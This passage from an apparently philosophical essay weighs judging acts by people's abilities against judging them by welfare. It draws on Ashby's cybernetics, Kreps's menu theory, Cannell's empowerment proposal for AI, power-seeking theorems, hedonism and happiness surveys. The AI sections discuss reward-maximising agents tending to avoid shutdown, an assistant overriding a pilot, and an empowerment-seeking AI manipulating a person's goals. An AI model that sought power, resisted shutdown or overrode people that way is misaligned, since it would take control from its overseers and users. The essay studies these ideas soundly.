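4. So we judge an act better by the abilities it leaves people with than by a forecast of their welfare.

The second premise has support from several fields, including cybernetics (the study of control in machines and organisms), biology, economics and AI research. The third step has had much less attention, although the conclusion depends on it.

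### Twelve disturbances and three responses

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave the best-known formal link between complexity and ability in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). His "law of requisite variety" limits how far anyone can control a result when things go wrong in many different ways.

Suppose a farmer faces twelve kinds of trouble, such as frost, drought and various pests, and has three remedies. Suppose any one remedy leads to a different result for each kind of trouble. Each remedy can produce a given result for only one kind of trouble, so at most three kinds can end in the same result. By choosing well among the remedies, she can reduce the number of different results from twelve to 12 / 3 = 4 at best. She would need at least twelve remedies to make every year turn out the same.

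In bits, the law is a subtraction:

variety of results ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

Here that is 3.58 − 1.58 = 2 bits, or four results. Ashby adds that someone who can hold a result steady against every disturbance can also choose the result. A farmer with enough remedies could decide what to harvest and get it whatever the weather.

The law sets only a minimum number of results. A fourth remedy lowers that minimum from four to three, but the farmer gains nothing if the remedy doesn't work. She also has to recognise each kind of trouble before she can choose the right remedy. Ashby stresses that the law "owes nothing to experiment", since it is a theorem about how we can arrange entries in a table. The theorem doesn't establish whether a person's life resembles such a table.

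A complex environment often doesn't require many different actions. A bacterium looking for food can only increase or decrease its random movement. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a short account of Ashby's principle, points out that this is normally enough for it to find food and escape poisons in quite a complex environment, because moving away solves many of its problems. Ashby allows for this. If each remedy gives the same result for two kinds of trouble, the farmer's minimum falls from four results to two.

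### What thinking is for

A related claim is the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's "environmental complexity thesis", that the function of cognition is to enable an agent to deal with complexity in its environment. *Naturalism and teleology* (Godfrey-Smith, 2012), the opening chapter of a book first published in 1996, presents this as the book's central idea. Anil Seth defends a variation in which complex behaviour, or a complex mechanism behind it, helps an organism respond well to a variable environment.

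But complexity alone does not make thinking useful. Suppose rice yields 10 units in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, and millet does the reverse. A farmer can learn to predict the year's weather from the sky.

| Weather | Expected yield without reading the sky | Expected yield with it | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always wet | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Wet or dry equally often, signs right 90% of the time | 5 | 9 | 4 |
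| Wet or dry equally often, signs right 50% of the time | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The farmer's skill is useful only if the weather varies and the sky gives reliable signs of it. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, contrast the view that cognition evolved to cope with complex, changing surroundings with the view that it exploits regularities in them. The farmer needs both variation and regularity. The complexity argument therefore requires a world that is too complicated for the helper to predict but regular enough for the person he helps to use her skills.

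Like the behavioural empowerment hypothesis, the thesis is about evolution, so it doesn't show that more thinking would make anyone's life go better.

### A second drink on the menu

Economists have worked out what options are worth to someone who doesn't know what she will want. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers a person who chooses a menu now and an item from it later. She never prefers a smaller menu to a larger one that contains it, and she may like two menus combined better than either alone. Kreps gives conditions under which such a person behaves as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. The value of a menu *A* is then

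*V*(*A*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × max *u*(*x*, *s*)

where *p*(*s*) is the probability that she will have tastes *s*, and the maximum is the value of the item *x* in *A* that she would like best with those tastes.

Suppose a host is planning drinks for a guest who will want either tea or coffee. The drink she wants is worth 1 to her and the other is worth 0.

| Chance that she will want tea | Tea only | Tea and coffee | Value of adding coffee |
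| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 |

The coffee is worth ten times as much in the first case as in the second, although both menus grow from one drink to two. A second pot of the same tea would add nothing in either case. Under Kreps's formula, an option adds value only if it matches a taste the guest might have, so the formula doesn't support simply counting options.

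The host might also have to choose between adding coffee and buying better tea, which is worth 1.2 to a guest who wants tea. If the chance that she wants tea is 50 per cent, the better tea adds 0.1 and the coffee adds 0.5, so he should add the coffee. If the chance is 95 per cent, the better tea adds 0.19 and the coffee adds 0.05, so he should buy the better tea. The two are equally good when the chance is five in six, or about 83 per cent.

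This model seems to need a list of everything she might come to want, which the first premise rules out. Kreps reinterpreted his analysis in 1992 as a model of unforeseen contingencies, and *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends it. Here a person acts as if she had coherent beliefs about a set of possible future preferences, and her choices among menus essentially determine that set. She can also prefer a smaller menu in some cases. A person can therefore sensibly value flexibility without listing what she needs it for. But the evidence for her possible preferences is her own choices, so a helper who has never seen her choose between menus lacks that evidence.

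### Cannell's argument from converging goals

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), the AI writer Jacob Cannell argues that a safe AI system would not need a detailed model of human values, because it could empower people instead. His reason is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that the same means are useful for very different final goals. A person who wants to write symphonies a century from now and one who wants to explore other planets will both do better with health, knowledge, wealth and influence. If the goals are distant enough, the best plan for almost any of them begins with gaining control over the future.

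Cannell expresses this as a limit. Suppose a person values each year at *β* times the year before, with *β* below 1. He claims that for a wide class of values, as *β* approaches 1, the plan that gives her the most power becomes the same as the plan that best serves her real values. He also thinks power is a safer target than a model of her values, because values change over time and errors in the model would grow, but she would need power whatever she came to want.

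His evidence includes simulations by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, in which an assistant tries to keep as many states as possible within another agent's reach. The assistant opened a door for the other agent and moved out of the way, without any information about the other agent's goal. When the assistant looked only a short way ahead, it blocked the other agent's path to keep that agent out of a tunnel with few options.

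Cannell includes "almost" in his title because he accepts that empowerment is a good proxy only for the long-term part of what people want. Someone who spends $100 on a good dinner gives up a little future control for pleasure now, and an AI designed only to maximize her empowerment would always favor keeping the money. Cannell suggests that the AI should learn people's short-term wishes directly and use empowerment for the rest. He thinks this still helps a great deal, because short-term wishes are much easier to learn than long-term ones.

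Readers of the essay doubted that the two parts separate neatly. Charlie Steiner compared a person's changing values to water running downhill. Some streams end in a nearby pond, but many rivers reach the same ocean, where nobody could tell where the water started. He argued that an AI that wanted him to be powerful would object to his spending power on anything, and would be willing to persuade him to want power for its own sake. Cannell replied that such an AI has no incentive to change anyone's long-term goals, and would have to keep a person recognisably the same for that person's empowerment to mean anything.

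Another reader asked how the formula would distinguish an AI that spends Monday earning money for a woman from one that spends Monday making her greedier, if both leave her richer for the rest of her life. Cannell answered that a superhuman AI could earn the money more effectively than she could, so it would have little reason to change her. That may be so, but if making her greedier were easy, an AI that aimed only to increase her power would have no reason to leave her as she is.

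A later reply to Cannell proposes a wider aim, which is that an AI should increase the diversity of options open to as many beings as possible, including animals and whole ecosystems, over the entire history of the universe. The AI should also tolerate choices that look wasteful, such as moving to a hut in the mountains, because they might turn out well for everyone. This aim avoids making all people alike, and Cannell is open to counting animals. But it greatly increases what the AI has to predict, and it provides no obvious way to rank a forest with many kinds of bird above one with equally many kinds of parasite.

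### What Turner and colleagues proved

Cannell appeals to "convergence to empowerment theorems". The closest well-known result is by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Its subject is an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and always follows the best possible plan. They define the agent's power in a state *s* as the average, over many possible reward functions *R*, of the best it could do from there:

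power(*s*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*) is the total reward under the best plan starting from *s*, and *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent cannot control. The factor in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward.

Suppose rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the agent can settle permanently in any of *k* states. If later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones, the agent's power is close to *k*/(*k* + 1), the average of the highest of *k* such numbers. Its power is therefore about ½ with one state, ⅔ with two and ¾ with three.

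A fork in the road illustrates the main theorem. The left road leads to village A, and the right road to a choice between B and C. A traveller will stay for good in the village she reaches, and the three are worth 1, 2 and 3 to her in some order. In four of the six possible orders, the best village is B or C, so she should go right. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for any assignment of rewards. If the larger set of places to settle contains a copy of the smaller one, and some technical conditions hold, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller. It follows that agents that maximise reward tend to avoid being switched off, since a machine that is off can no longer reach any other state.

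This comes close to proving the second premise, but only in a sense of "most goals" that counts every rearrangement equally. If the traveller's family lives in A, she should go left, even though four of the six rearrangements favour the right road. Turner and colleagues recognise that some reward functions may be likelier than others, and that AI designers don't choose them at random. They add that most real tasks involve hidden information, and that trained systems rarely find the best plan. They still expect the main conclusions to carry over, and Turner extends the theory to learned behaviour in a chapter of his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

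They also suggest that the incentive to seek power is probably stronger in more complex environments. The complexity argument depends most on this claim, but they offer it as an intuition, without proof.

The theorem is also weaker than Cannell's claim that plans converge. Turner and colleagues show that gaining power can be a detour. In one of their examples, one of two available moves leads to more power (¾ against ⅔) but is the best move for only a third of reward functions. A walker could face the same choice if one path climbs to a hill village and a valley road leads to two others. She can still reach the valley road from the hill village, so climbing leaves her three places to settle and the valley road leaves two. But if each village is equally likely to suit her best, the climb is wasted effort two times in three.

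Finally, their measure of power differs from empowerment, so even a perfect proof about power would not automatically apply to empowerment. In one of their examples, empowerment keeps switching between values depending on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it never settles on a long-run value.

### When the helper knows more, or looks less far ahead

If the complexity argument succeeds, it supports ability as a proxy for welfare. In Kreps's formula, all of a menu's value comes from the drink the guest will eventually choose. If the host learned that the guest would certainly want tea, also offering coffee would add no value. Someone who thinks options have final value would still value the coffee option in that case, so they need a different argument.

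The argument is therefore strongest when the helper doesn't know people's goals and can't easily find them out. But he can often ask. If the host asks his guest what she would like and brings only that, she gets a drink worth 1, the same as she would from the full menu. A traveller can tell a passing driver where she wants to sleep tonight, but not where she will want to live in ten years. The complexity argument gives the driver little reason to ignore her answer about tonight.

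How far ahead an assistant looks also matters. In experiments by Du and colleagues, an assistant helped people land a simulated spacecraft. One reader of Cannell's essay noted that when the designers gave the pilot's empowerment too much weight, the assistant overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft in the air can still go anywhere. Cannell answered that the game is too short, and that if the pilot had limited fuel and a life to live after the mission, a safe landing would keep the most options open.

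He is probably right about the spacecraft, but a longer horizon causes problems in other cases. Suppose a woman has $1,000 that earns 5 per cent a year. Each year, she will have more options the next year if she spends nothing, so a helper who always looks one year ahead will keep advising her to wait. After forty years, she has about $7,040 and has bought nothing. Looking further ahead makes the advice worse until the horizon reaches her death. Cannell suggests matching the AI's discount rate to the person's. That would help, but the AI would need to know how she weighs the present against the future, which is a fact about her values.

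### Forecasting ability is also hard

The third step in the argument assumes that effects on ability are easier to predict than effects on welfare. The philosopher James Lenman gives a reason to doubt that anyone can predict either very far. In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), he imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. Some two thousand years later, her descendant Adolf Hitler is born. Almost any act can affect who meets whom, and so which people are born, which means that the effects we can foresee are a tiny part of the whole. Consequentialists often reply that we may ignore the unforeseeable effects because they are as likely to be good as bad, but Lenman doubts that ignorance entitles us to assume good and bad are equally likely.

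Judging by ability doesn't avoid the problem. The bandit's mercy eventually affected what millions of people were able to do, just as it affected their happiness. Someone could count only the abilities of people alive today, but a hedonist could likewise count only the happiness of people alive today.

The AI helper Cannell describes first learns to predict how the whole world will develop, including the people in it, and then estimates how much power each person has. An AI that aimed at happiness would need to make the same predictions first.

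Judging by ability does let a helper leave out one part of the forecast. He still has to predict whether a bridge will last, but not whether a traveller will want to cross it, which he would also need to know to predict her welfare. Suppose a stone bridge has a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years and a wooden one 20 per cent, and he thinks there is a one-half chance that she will want to cross in either case. The chance that a bridge is standing when she wants it is then 30 per cent for stone and 10 per cent for wood, so the stone bridge's chance is three times the wooden one's whether or not he includes her wishes. When he has no reason to think she is more likely to want one bridge than the other, judging by options therefore gives the same ranking as forecasting her welfare.

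Judging by ability has a greater advantage when helpers are overconfident. A host who feels 95 per cent sure that his guest wants tea, when the true figure is 50, gives up half a unit of expected value by leaving out the coffee. The rule "offer both" protects her from his mistake. This is a good reason to use ability as a decision rule, but it depends on how often helpers misjudge people and whether they judge abilities any better. They may judge abilities worse. One of Cannell's readers said he had no idea how to spend a trillion dollars to "empower" his pet turtle, whereas keeping it warm and fed would be much easier.

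### Leaving the response to the person on the spot

A better argument from complexity doesn't need the third step. A person with ability can wait to see what happens before choosing what to do, whereas a helper who arranges a particular result has to decide in advance.

Ashby's law gives some idea of how much this matters when there are many people. Suppose a hundred farms each independently face twelve kinds of trouble. Together they face about 358 bits of disturbance. A minister who chooses one of three policies for all the farms at once can remove at most 1.6 bits of it. If each farmer has three remedies and chooses for herself, together they can remove up to 158 bits, even if none of them is cleverer than the minister. Ashby made the same point about dictators, arguing that by this law Hitler's own power to regulate Germany was only that of one man, although his control was commonly said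 to be total.

A ministry that wants good harvests therefore has a reason to teach farmers remedies and let them apply those remedies themselves. This holds only if the farmers can recognise their own problems and their remedies don't harm each other's farms. A pesticide that protects one farm may poison a neighbour's bees, and the farmers might then do better under a single rule.

### Success without skill

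If people need ability because the world is complex, a helper could also make their part of the world simpler. The farmer who has three remedies and faces twelve kinds of trouble gets at least four different results. Teaching her a fourth remedy lowers that minimum to three. A greenhouse that keeps out nine kinds of trouble lowers it to one, because she then has a remedy for each of the three that remain. Her harvest can then be the same every year, although she is no more skilled than before.

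*The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this effect "buffering" and treats it as an exception to the idea that only a variety of responses can reduce variety. Organisms also change their own surroundings. Bedau (1996) discusses how far they do so in *The Extent to which Organisms Construct their Environments*, a commentary on Godfrey-Smith's book.

Removing possibilities can even help people get what they want. Turner and colleagues describe a place where an agent has an enormous number of actions. On one side, half of them lead to one outcome and half to another. The other side has three outcomes, but two of them each depend on a single action that the agent would never find in practice. With random rewards and the best possible plan, the second side gives more power, ¾ against ⅔, but it gives only ½ to an agent that knows only what it could realistically discover. Someone who wanted to help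 this agent could send it to the side with fewer outcomes.

A capability theorist can praise help like the greenhouse, but someone who values intelligence itself would have no reason to. The complexity of the world doesn't show which of them is right, and in any case Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence gives the most weight to simple environments.

Simplifying a task can also make people less skilled at it. Suppose the stranded traveller plans three routes in ten correctly. The map lesson would raise this to eight, while a satellite navigator would get nine right. But if she relies on the navigator, she will eventually plan only two in ten correctly without it. She still succeeds more often with the navigator than with the lesson, as long as it stops working on fewer than one journey in seven.

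## The objection that only experiences matter

Hedonists hold that an act is good or bad only because of the mental states it causes, so they see no value in an ability that never improves anyone's experience. They would compare the map lesson with the navigator by asking how the traveller will feel during and after her journeys.

### Pleasure as the only good

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham measured a pleasure by its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness, by how many people it reaches, and by its "fecundity", the chance that further pleasures will follow it. Abilities count under fecundity because they can lead to later pleasures. Suppose a child can spend two hours at a fair, at 4 units of pleasure an hour, or in a reading lesson, at 1 unit an hour. If there is an even chance that the lesson leads to 200 hours of reading at 2 units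 an hour, the fair is worth 8 units and the lesson 2 + (½ × 400) = 202. So a hedonist will usually favour things that add to people's abilities or options, such as lessons and bridges.

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick admitted that people speak of knowledge and freedom as good in themselves, but replied that common sense praises such things roughly in proportion to the happiness they produce. He also observed that people often get more pleasure when they don't aim at it, which he called the paradox of hedonism. A hedonist would therefore expect sensible people to pursue knowledge and freedom for their own sake, which could explain why these seem to have final value even if they have none. But someone who thinks freedom does have final value would expect much the same pattern, since people tend to enjoy what they think is good.

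*Hedonism Reconsidered* (Crisp, 2006) attributes hedonism's decline mainly to the objections that it reduces all value to a common denominator and that it would recommend a life inside a machine. A 2003 draft of the paper limits the theory to what is good for a person. To judge acts, we have to add a principle such as Bentham's, that the right act produces the most pleasure for everyone.

Hedonists also need to explain what a good meal, a brisk walk and a piece of music have in common, since they feel so different. In the 2003 draft, Crisp says that a person enjoys an experience if she wants it, while having it, because of how it feels. In the published paper, he instead argues that all enjoyment shares a "feeling tone". Tännsjö (2007), in *Narrow Hedonism*, thinks the problem disappears if we consider how a creature's situation feels to it, without looking for an ingredient that all pleasures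 share.

The first objection is easiest to see in an example that Crisp's draft repeats from his earlier work. A soul in heaven must choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who dies at 77, and the life of an oyster, which feels mild pleasure like that of floating drunk in a warm bath. The oyster can live as long as the soul likes. If Haydn has 100 units of pleasure a year and the oyster has 1, the oyster's total pleasure exceeds Haydn's after 7,700 years.

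Crisp answers that pleasures can differ so much in quality that no amount of one makes up for losing the other. Someone who has enjoyed both *Pride and Prejudice* and cold lemonade may judge that she would never enjoy any amount of lemonade as much as the novel. Tännsjö thinks that anyone who ranks pleasures as higher and lower, as Mill did, is relying on intuitions that aren't hedonistic. If he is right, people who would choose Haydn's life however long the oyster lived must value something besides pleasure, and what Haydn was able to do is an obvious candidate.

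Crisp then supposes that the angel in charge could make the soul want oyster pleasures very strongly. He accepts that the oyster's life would then be better for that soul. Sen and Nussbaum would see this as an extreme case of adaptive preferences.

### A pain that closes no option

Suppose two sisters, Ines and Marta, have the same income, skills and friends, and the same ways of living open to them. But Marta's jaw has ached constantly for years, though she works, sleeps and concentrates as well as Ines does. A doctor can end the ache with one injection.

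Almost everyone would say that the injection does Marta a great deal of good, and that the good is in how she feels. But if only effects on ability mattered, it would do her no good, because she can do nothing after it that she couldn't do before.

Nussbaum can agree, because her list includes being able to avoid pain that serves no purpose. By her standard the sisters were never equal, since Ines could be free of pain and Marta could not. The hedonist can then ask why the list includes this ability. The natural answer is that pain feels bad, a reason that has nothing to do with ability.

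The formal measures do worse. Suppose there are 1,024 possible goals, one of which is to be free of pain. Both sisters can reach all the others with certainty, but only Ines can reach that one. On Heitzig and Potham's measure, Ines has 10 bits of power and Marta has 9.9986. The injection adds about 0.0014 bits, the same as any other extra goal, such as being able to watch one more television channel.

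Marta's case is strong evidence that ability isn't the only thing that matters. It doesn't show that only experience matters, since someone can value both. To show that, a hedonist needs a case in which a person has everything except good experiences. Crisp's draft describes a woman called R, who writes a great novel, makes scientific advances and runs her own life. She takes no pleasure in any of it, but she doesn't suffer either. Crisp doubts that such a life has any value for her.

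Many people will share his doubt, but it fits equally well with the hybrid theory that Hurka discusses, which gives achievement little value unless the person enjoys it. Crisp objects that if appreciating a novel can add value alongside enjoyment, it should be able to add value by itself. This is awkward for the draft's account, in which an experience is good for someone because it is an experience and she wants it. Crisp doesn't accept that wanting something other than an experience, such as a friendship, is enough to make it good for her. If he can require both conditions, so can the hybrid theorist. The published paper avoids this difficulty by appealing to feeling tone, which makes pleasantness a feature of the experience itself.

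### Nozick's experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Someone floating in its tank might think she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in, and concluded that besides having experiences, they want to actually do things, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with a reality that people did not make.

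In his draft, Crisp compares two whole lives instead of asking whether to plug in. P writes a great novel, makes discoveries, is kind and brave, and enjoys it all. Q spends her whole life connected to a machine that replays P's experiences, so the two lives feel exactly the same. A hedonist has to say that they are equally good for the women who live them, and Crisp concedes that most of us will recoil from this.

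Crisp suggests several ways to explain the reaction. People usually enjoy the things on Nozick's list, so valuing them is a good rule for becoming happy. Early human groups probably gave food and esteem to members who achieved a lot, which may be why people now prize achievement for itself. But Crisp acknowledges that pleasure has an evolutionary history too. He replies that pleasure's value seems to depend less on other people's opinions, but someone who values achievement could deny this.

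Even if Nozick is right, his argument only indirectly supports judging acts by ability, because Q mainly lacks functionings, such as writing a novel or helping a friend. To test whether capability itself has final value, we would have to compare two women with the same experiences and deeds, one of whom had many more options that she never used or thought about. This case is like that of the unused bridge, and far fewer people have a strong reaction to it.

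The machine also creates a problem for empowerment. Q has none, because nothing she does can alter the recording she is receiving. But if the machine responded to a woman's choices just as the real world would, she would have as much empowerment inside it as outside, since empowerment counts only effects she can sense. A helper who maximised her empowerment would then have no more reason than a hedonist to let her out.

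### Why people refuse to plug in

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes how confidence in Nozick's argument has weakened. People may refuse the machine for reasons unrelated to the value of reality. They may worry about abandoning their children, fail to imagine a machine that never breaks down, or prefer the life they already have, a tendency called status quo bias.

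Felipe De Brigard tested the experience machine thought experiment in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by reversing it. He asked 72 American students to imagine learning that they had been living in an experience machine all along and could now leave. The description of their life outside the machine differed between groups.

| Life outside the machine | Chose to leave |
| --- | --- |
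| No information | 54% |
| Prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If participants had valued contact with reality above almost everything else, far more of them would have left. If they cared only about pleasure, those without information would have had little reason to give up a life they knew for one they didn't, yet about half chose to. One would also expect more than half of the artists to have left for Monaco. De Brigard explains the results by people's reluctance to abandon the life they have, whether real or simulated. That reluctance may be a bias, but some of it may also be loyalty to particular friends and projects, which isn't a hedonist's reason either. Each group had only about 24 people, so the 54 per cent is compatible with a true figure from roughly 35 to 72 per cent.

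De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds risk aversion as a possible explanation and points out that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. Some philosophers reply to experiments like these that professionals' judgments about such cases deserve more trust than students' first reactions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the expertise objection. The comparison between P and Q is a better reply, because nobody in it gives up a familiar life. If people still think P's life is better for her, status quo bias does not obviously explain why.

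### What surveys can measure

People can report how they feel, but researchers have also developed questionnaires about what people are able to do. Both methods miss something, so hedonism may have less of a practical advantage than it seems to.

| Method | What people report | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experience sampling | How they feel when a device prompts them at random times | Feelings that the prompt interrupts |
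| Day reconstruction | How they felt in each episode of the previous day | Whatever they forget or remember wrongly |
| Life-satisfaction scale | How satisfied they are with their life, often from 0 to 10 | How their hours feel |
| ICECAP-A | How much they *can* have of five things | Which of the five they can have together |
| Surveys by Anand and colleagues | Answers to more than 60 questions based on Nussbaum's list | Options they wrongly think they have or lack |

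Experience sampling comes closest to measuring what hedonists care about, but Crisp's draft lists several ways it could go wrong. Repeated prompts may irritate people or make them answer lazily, and a prompt may interrupt an activity they were enjoying too much to notice how they felt.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues developed the day reconstruction method in 2004 to avoid interrupting people during their day. They asked 909 employed women in Texas to divide the previous day into episodes and rate their feelings in each one from 0 to 6. Researchers can average these ratings, weighting each by how long the episode lasted. If a woman gives a 3 to eight hours at work and a 5 to two hours with friends, her average is (24 + 10)/10 = 3.4.

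On average, the women's positive feelings scored 4.19 while they watched television and 3.86 while they looked after their children. A hedonist can count the long-term happiness that children bring, or accept that an hour of television is often better than an hour of childcare. Many parents would say that the ratings leave out their reasons for looking after their children.

People answer a life-satisfaction question by judging their life as a whole, so it doesn't strictly measure experience. Marta might rate her life 9 out of 10 even though she is in pain every hour. Crisp doubts that being satisfied with one's life is a good at all unless the satisfaction itself feels good.

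### Options that nobody uses

The health economist Hareth Al-Janabi and colleagues published ICECAP-A in 2012 as a way to evaluate health and social care by adults' capabilities. It covers stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. For each one, people choose one of four statements, ranging from being able to have it fully to not being able to have it at all. A formula based on the judgments of the British public turns each of the 1,024 possible sets of answers into a score from 0 (no capability) to 1 (full capability).

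One of ICECAP-A's five questions is about enjoyment, so it partly measures how people's lives feel. Marta would probably report that she can have less enjoyment than Ines can, so her answers may reflect her ache, which a count of her options would not. But the questions cover each capability separately, so the answers don't show trade-offs like Leila's.

The economist Paul Anand and colleagues, including Ian Carter and Martin van Hees, wrote a longer questionnaire in *The Development of Capability Indicators* (2009). They found that answers about many areas of life, not only material circumstances, correlated with life satisfaction.

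The main difficulty with all such surveys is that an unused option leaves nothing to observe. A researcher can record that a woman stays at home every evening, but not whether she could have gone out. The woman may not know either. Suppose 100 women say that they could take a bus into town, but only 40 have ever tried, and 10 of those found that the last bus home leaves too early. If the other 60 would have the same luck, about 25 of the 100 don't have the option, and 15 of them will never find out. (Those who have tried may also differ from those who haven't, so even this estimate is uncertain.)

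Asking people for their reasons helps a little, since a vegetarian and a woman who can't afford meat would give different reasons for not eating it. But adaptive preferences can distort the answers.

### Freedom and happiness go together

Most of the large surveys avoid this difficulty by asking how free people feel. The World Values Survey asks them to rate, from 1 to 10, how much freedom of choice and control they have over how their lives turn out. Inglehart and colleagues (2008) used these surveys and found that happiness rose between 1981 and 2007 in 45 of the 52 countries with long enough records. In *Happiness, Freedom and Control*, Paolo Verme (2009) analysed the answers of more than 250,000 people in 84 countries and found that answers to the freedom question predicted life satisfaction better than health, employment, income, marriage or religion did. They were a better predictor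 for people who thought that results depend on their own efforts than for those who believed in fate.

Newer surveys still ask about freedom. The research institute IISD (2026) reports that a sense of freedom is one factor the *World Happiness Report 2026* uses to explain differences between countries, although only people's ratings of their own lives determine the rankings. Our World in Data's *Self-reported freedom* presents results from the Global Flourishing Study, which asks more than 200,000 people in over 20 countries whether they have the freedom to pursue what is important to them. The study tries to question the same people every year, which should help researchers find out whether people become happier after they start to feel freer, though some participants drop out.

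Part of the link between feeling free and being happy may arise because happier people feel freer. *Life Satisfaction*, an analysis of World Values Survey data, warns that people may also misreport their own situation. *Freedom and Happiness in Nations* separates actual freedom, the possibility of choosing, from people's attitudes to freedom. Asking people how free they feel does not cleanly measure either.

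Happiness may also help bring about political freedom. Inglehart (2009) found that happiness seemed to contribute more to democracy than democracy did to happiness. Well-being fell in several post-Soviet states after communism collapsed, although free choice still predicted happiness better than political rights alone did.

Roberto Foa, one of Inglehart's co-authors in 2008, is quoted in PopMatters' *Happy nations* as saying that the link between free choice and rising happiness suggests we should judge development by freedoms and capabilities, not by income per head. If happiness is the goal, this is reasonable advice about how to achieve it. But it doesn't support the view that freedom is valuable for its own sake, because a hedonist could accept all the data and recommend the same policies.

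Better data would not settle whether only experiences matter. Suppose an experiment proved that each extra unit of freedom causes two extra units of happiness. People who valued only freedom, only happiness, or both would all rank the same societies highest. They would disagree only about cases where more freedom did not bring more happiness, as may have happened in the post-Soviet states. A woman there might have gained the right to vote and travel but become less happy because prices had risen.

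### Evidence of worth and worth itself

A mental state can be evidence that an act was good without being what made it good. When a patient says that her chest no longer hurts, her doctor may take this as a sign that an infection has cleared. The relief is good in itself, but he cares mostly about the infection. Similarly, a capability theorist can use happiness surveys to check her own measure. If people who supposedly gained a bus service are no happier than before, the bus may not actually run. A hedonist can likewise count people's options as a proxy for their happiness.

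Crisp's draft separates two questions that these uses tend to conflate: which things are good for people, and what makes them good. Two philosophers might agree that all pleasant experiences, and nothing else, are good. They could still disagree about whether these experiences are good because they are pleasant or because they fulfil human nature, and no correlation could show who is right.

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore argued against settling such questions by definition. If "good" simply meant "pleasant", then asking "this is pleasant, but is it good?" would be the same as asking "this is pleasant, but is it pleasant?", which nobody who understands the words needs to ask. But the first question seems open to a thoughtful person. Moore concluded that goodness and pleasantness are different properties. The argument works equally well against defining "good" as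 "adds to people's capabilities" or "raises the total in bits".

Naturalists, who think that goodness is a property that science or ordinary experience can investigate, reply that Moore confused words with the things they refer to. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, because "water" and "H₂O" differ in meaning, but water was H₂O all along. In the same way, goodness might turn out to be pleasure even though "good" doesn't mean "pleasant".

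This reply seems correct about what Moore proved. But chemists had independent ways to find out what water is made of, such as splitting it into gases. It is much less clear what would be a similar discovery about goodness, since people who disagree about Marta or the experience machine may agree on every measurable fact. So the naturalist has shown that hedonism could be true in this way, but still needs arguments like Sidgwick's to show that it is. The same holds for someone who identifies goodness with ability. Sidgwick did not rely on a definition, and Moore credited him with recognising that "good" has none.

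### When people aim at the score

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once a government uses them for control. Suppose a clinic has ten spare staff hours a week. An hour of treatment raises patients' comfort by 1 unit and their average comfort rating by 1 point. An hour spent persuading them to give high ratings raises the rating by 2 points and doesn't change their comfort. While nothing depends on the ratings, the staff spend all ten hours on treatment, and the ratings are accurate. If funding comes to depend on the ratings, the clinic can gain 20 points by spending all ten hours on persuasion, without improving comfort.

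A dispute of this kind arose in the United States. Medicare, the public health insurer for older people, based part of its hospital payments on patient surveys that included questions about pain control. Doctors complained that this rewarded hospitals for prescribing opioids generously. In 2016 Medicare's administrators decided to drop the pain questions from the payment formula, although they knew of no studies showing that the scores had affected prescribing.

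Ability scores can be distorted in the same way. If a care home's funding depends on ICECAP-A, its manager can tell residents that they may go out whenever they like, then make outings so hard to arrange that residents give up after asking once. Residents who never ask may sincerely report that they are independent. Because people leave so many of their options unused, false claims about ability are hard to expose, as are false claims about feelings, which only the person who has them can experience.

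Sometimes the quantity itself rises, not just the reports of it. If the manager gives the residents a drug that makes them content to sit in locked rooms, they feel better. A hedonist has to count this as an improvement unless it leads to worse feelings later, whereas Nussbaum would call it a serious harm. If the manager instead fits every lamp with a thousand brightness settings, the residents do have more options, but the hedonist will say that nobody has gained anything.

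## Harmful powers, unwanted options and violated rights

Judging actions by their effect on people's abilities gives a more plausible verdict on the care home's drugged residents than judging by feelings does, but it seems to give badly wrong verdicts in other cases. Giving a robber a gun increases the robber's abilities, taking a vow reduces a monk's, and breaking a promise to a dying friend may not change anyone's abilities at all.

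### Arming an aggressor

Suppose a man wants a gun so that he can extort money from shopkeepers. If a helper considers only the effect on the man, handing over the gun looks like a good act because it gives him more options. The helper could avoid this conclusion by counting everyone and subtracting what the shopkeepers lose, or by giving no credit for options that aren't worth having.

The philosopher Joseph Raz values personal autonomy but discounts bad options in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) summarises his conditions for autonomy as appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. Raz adds that autonomy is valuable only when a person uses it to pursue something good. The range therefore needs to include only morally acceptable options, and having the power to rob people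 adds nothing to it.

The table compares the two approaches using invented figures, in bits. The victims lose options worth having, so their losses count in full under both approaches.

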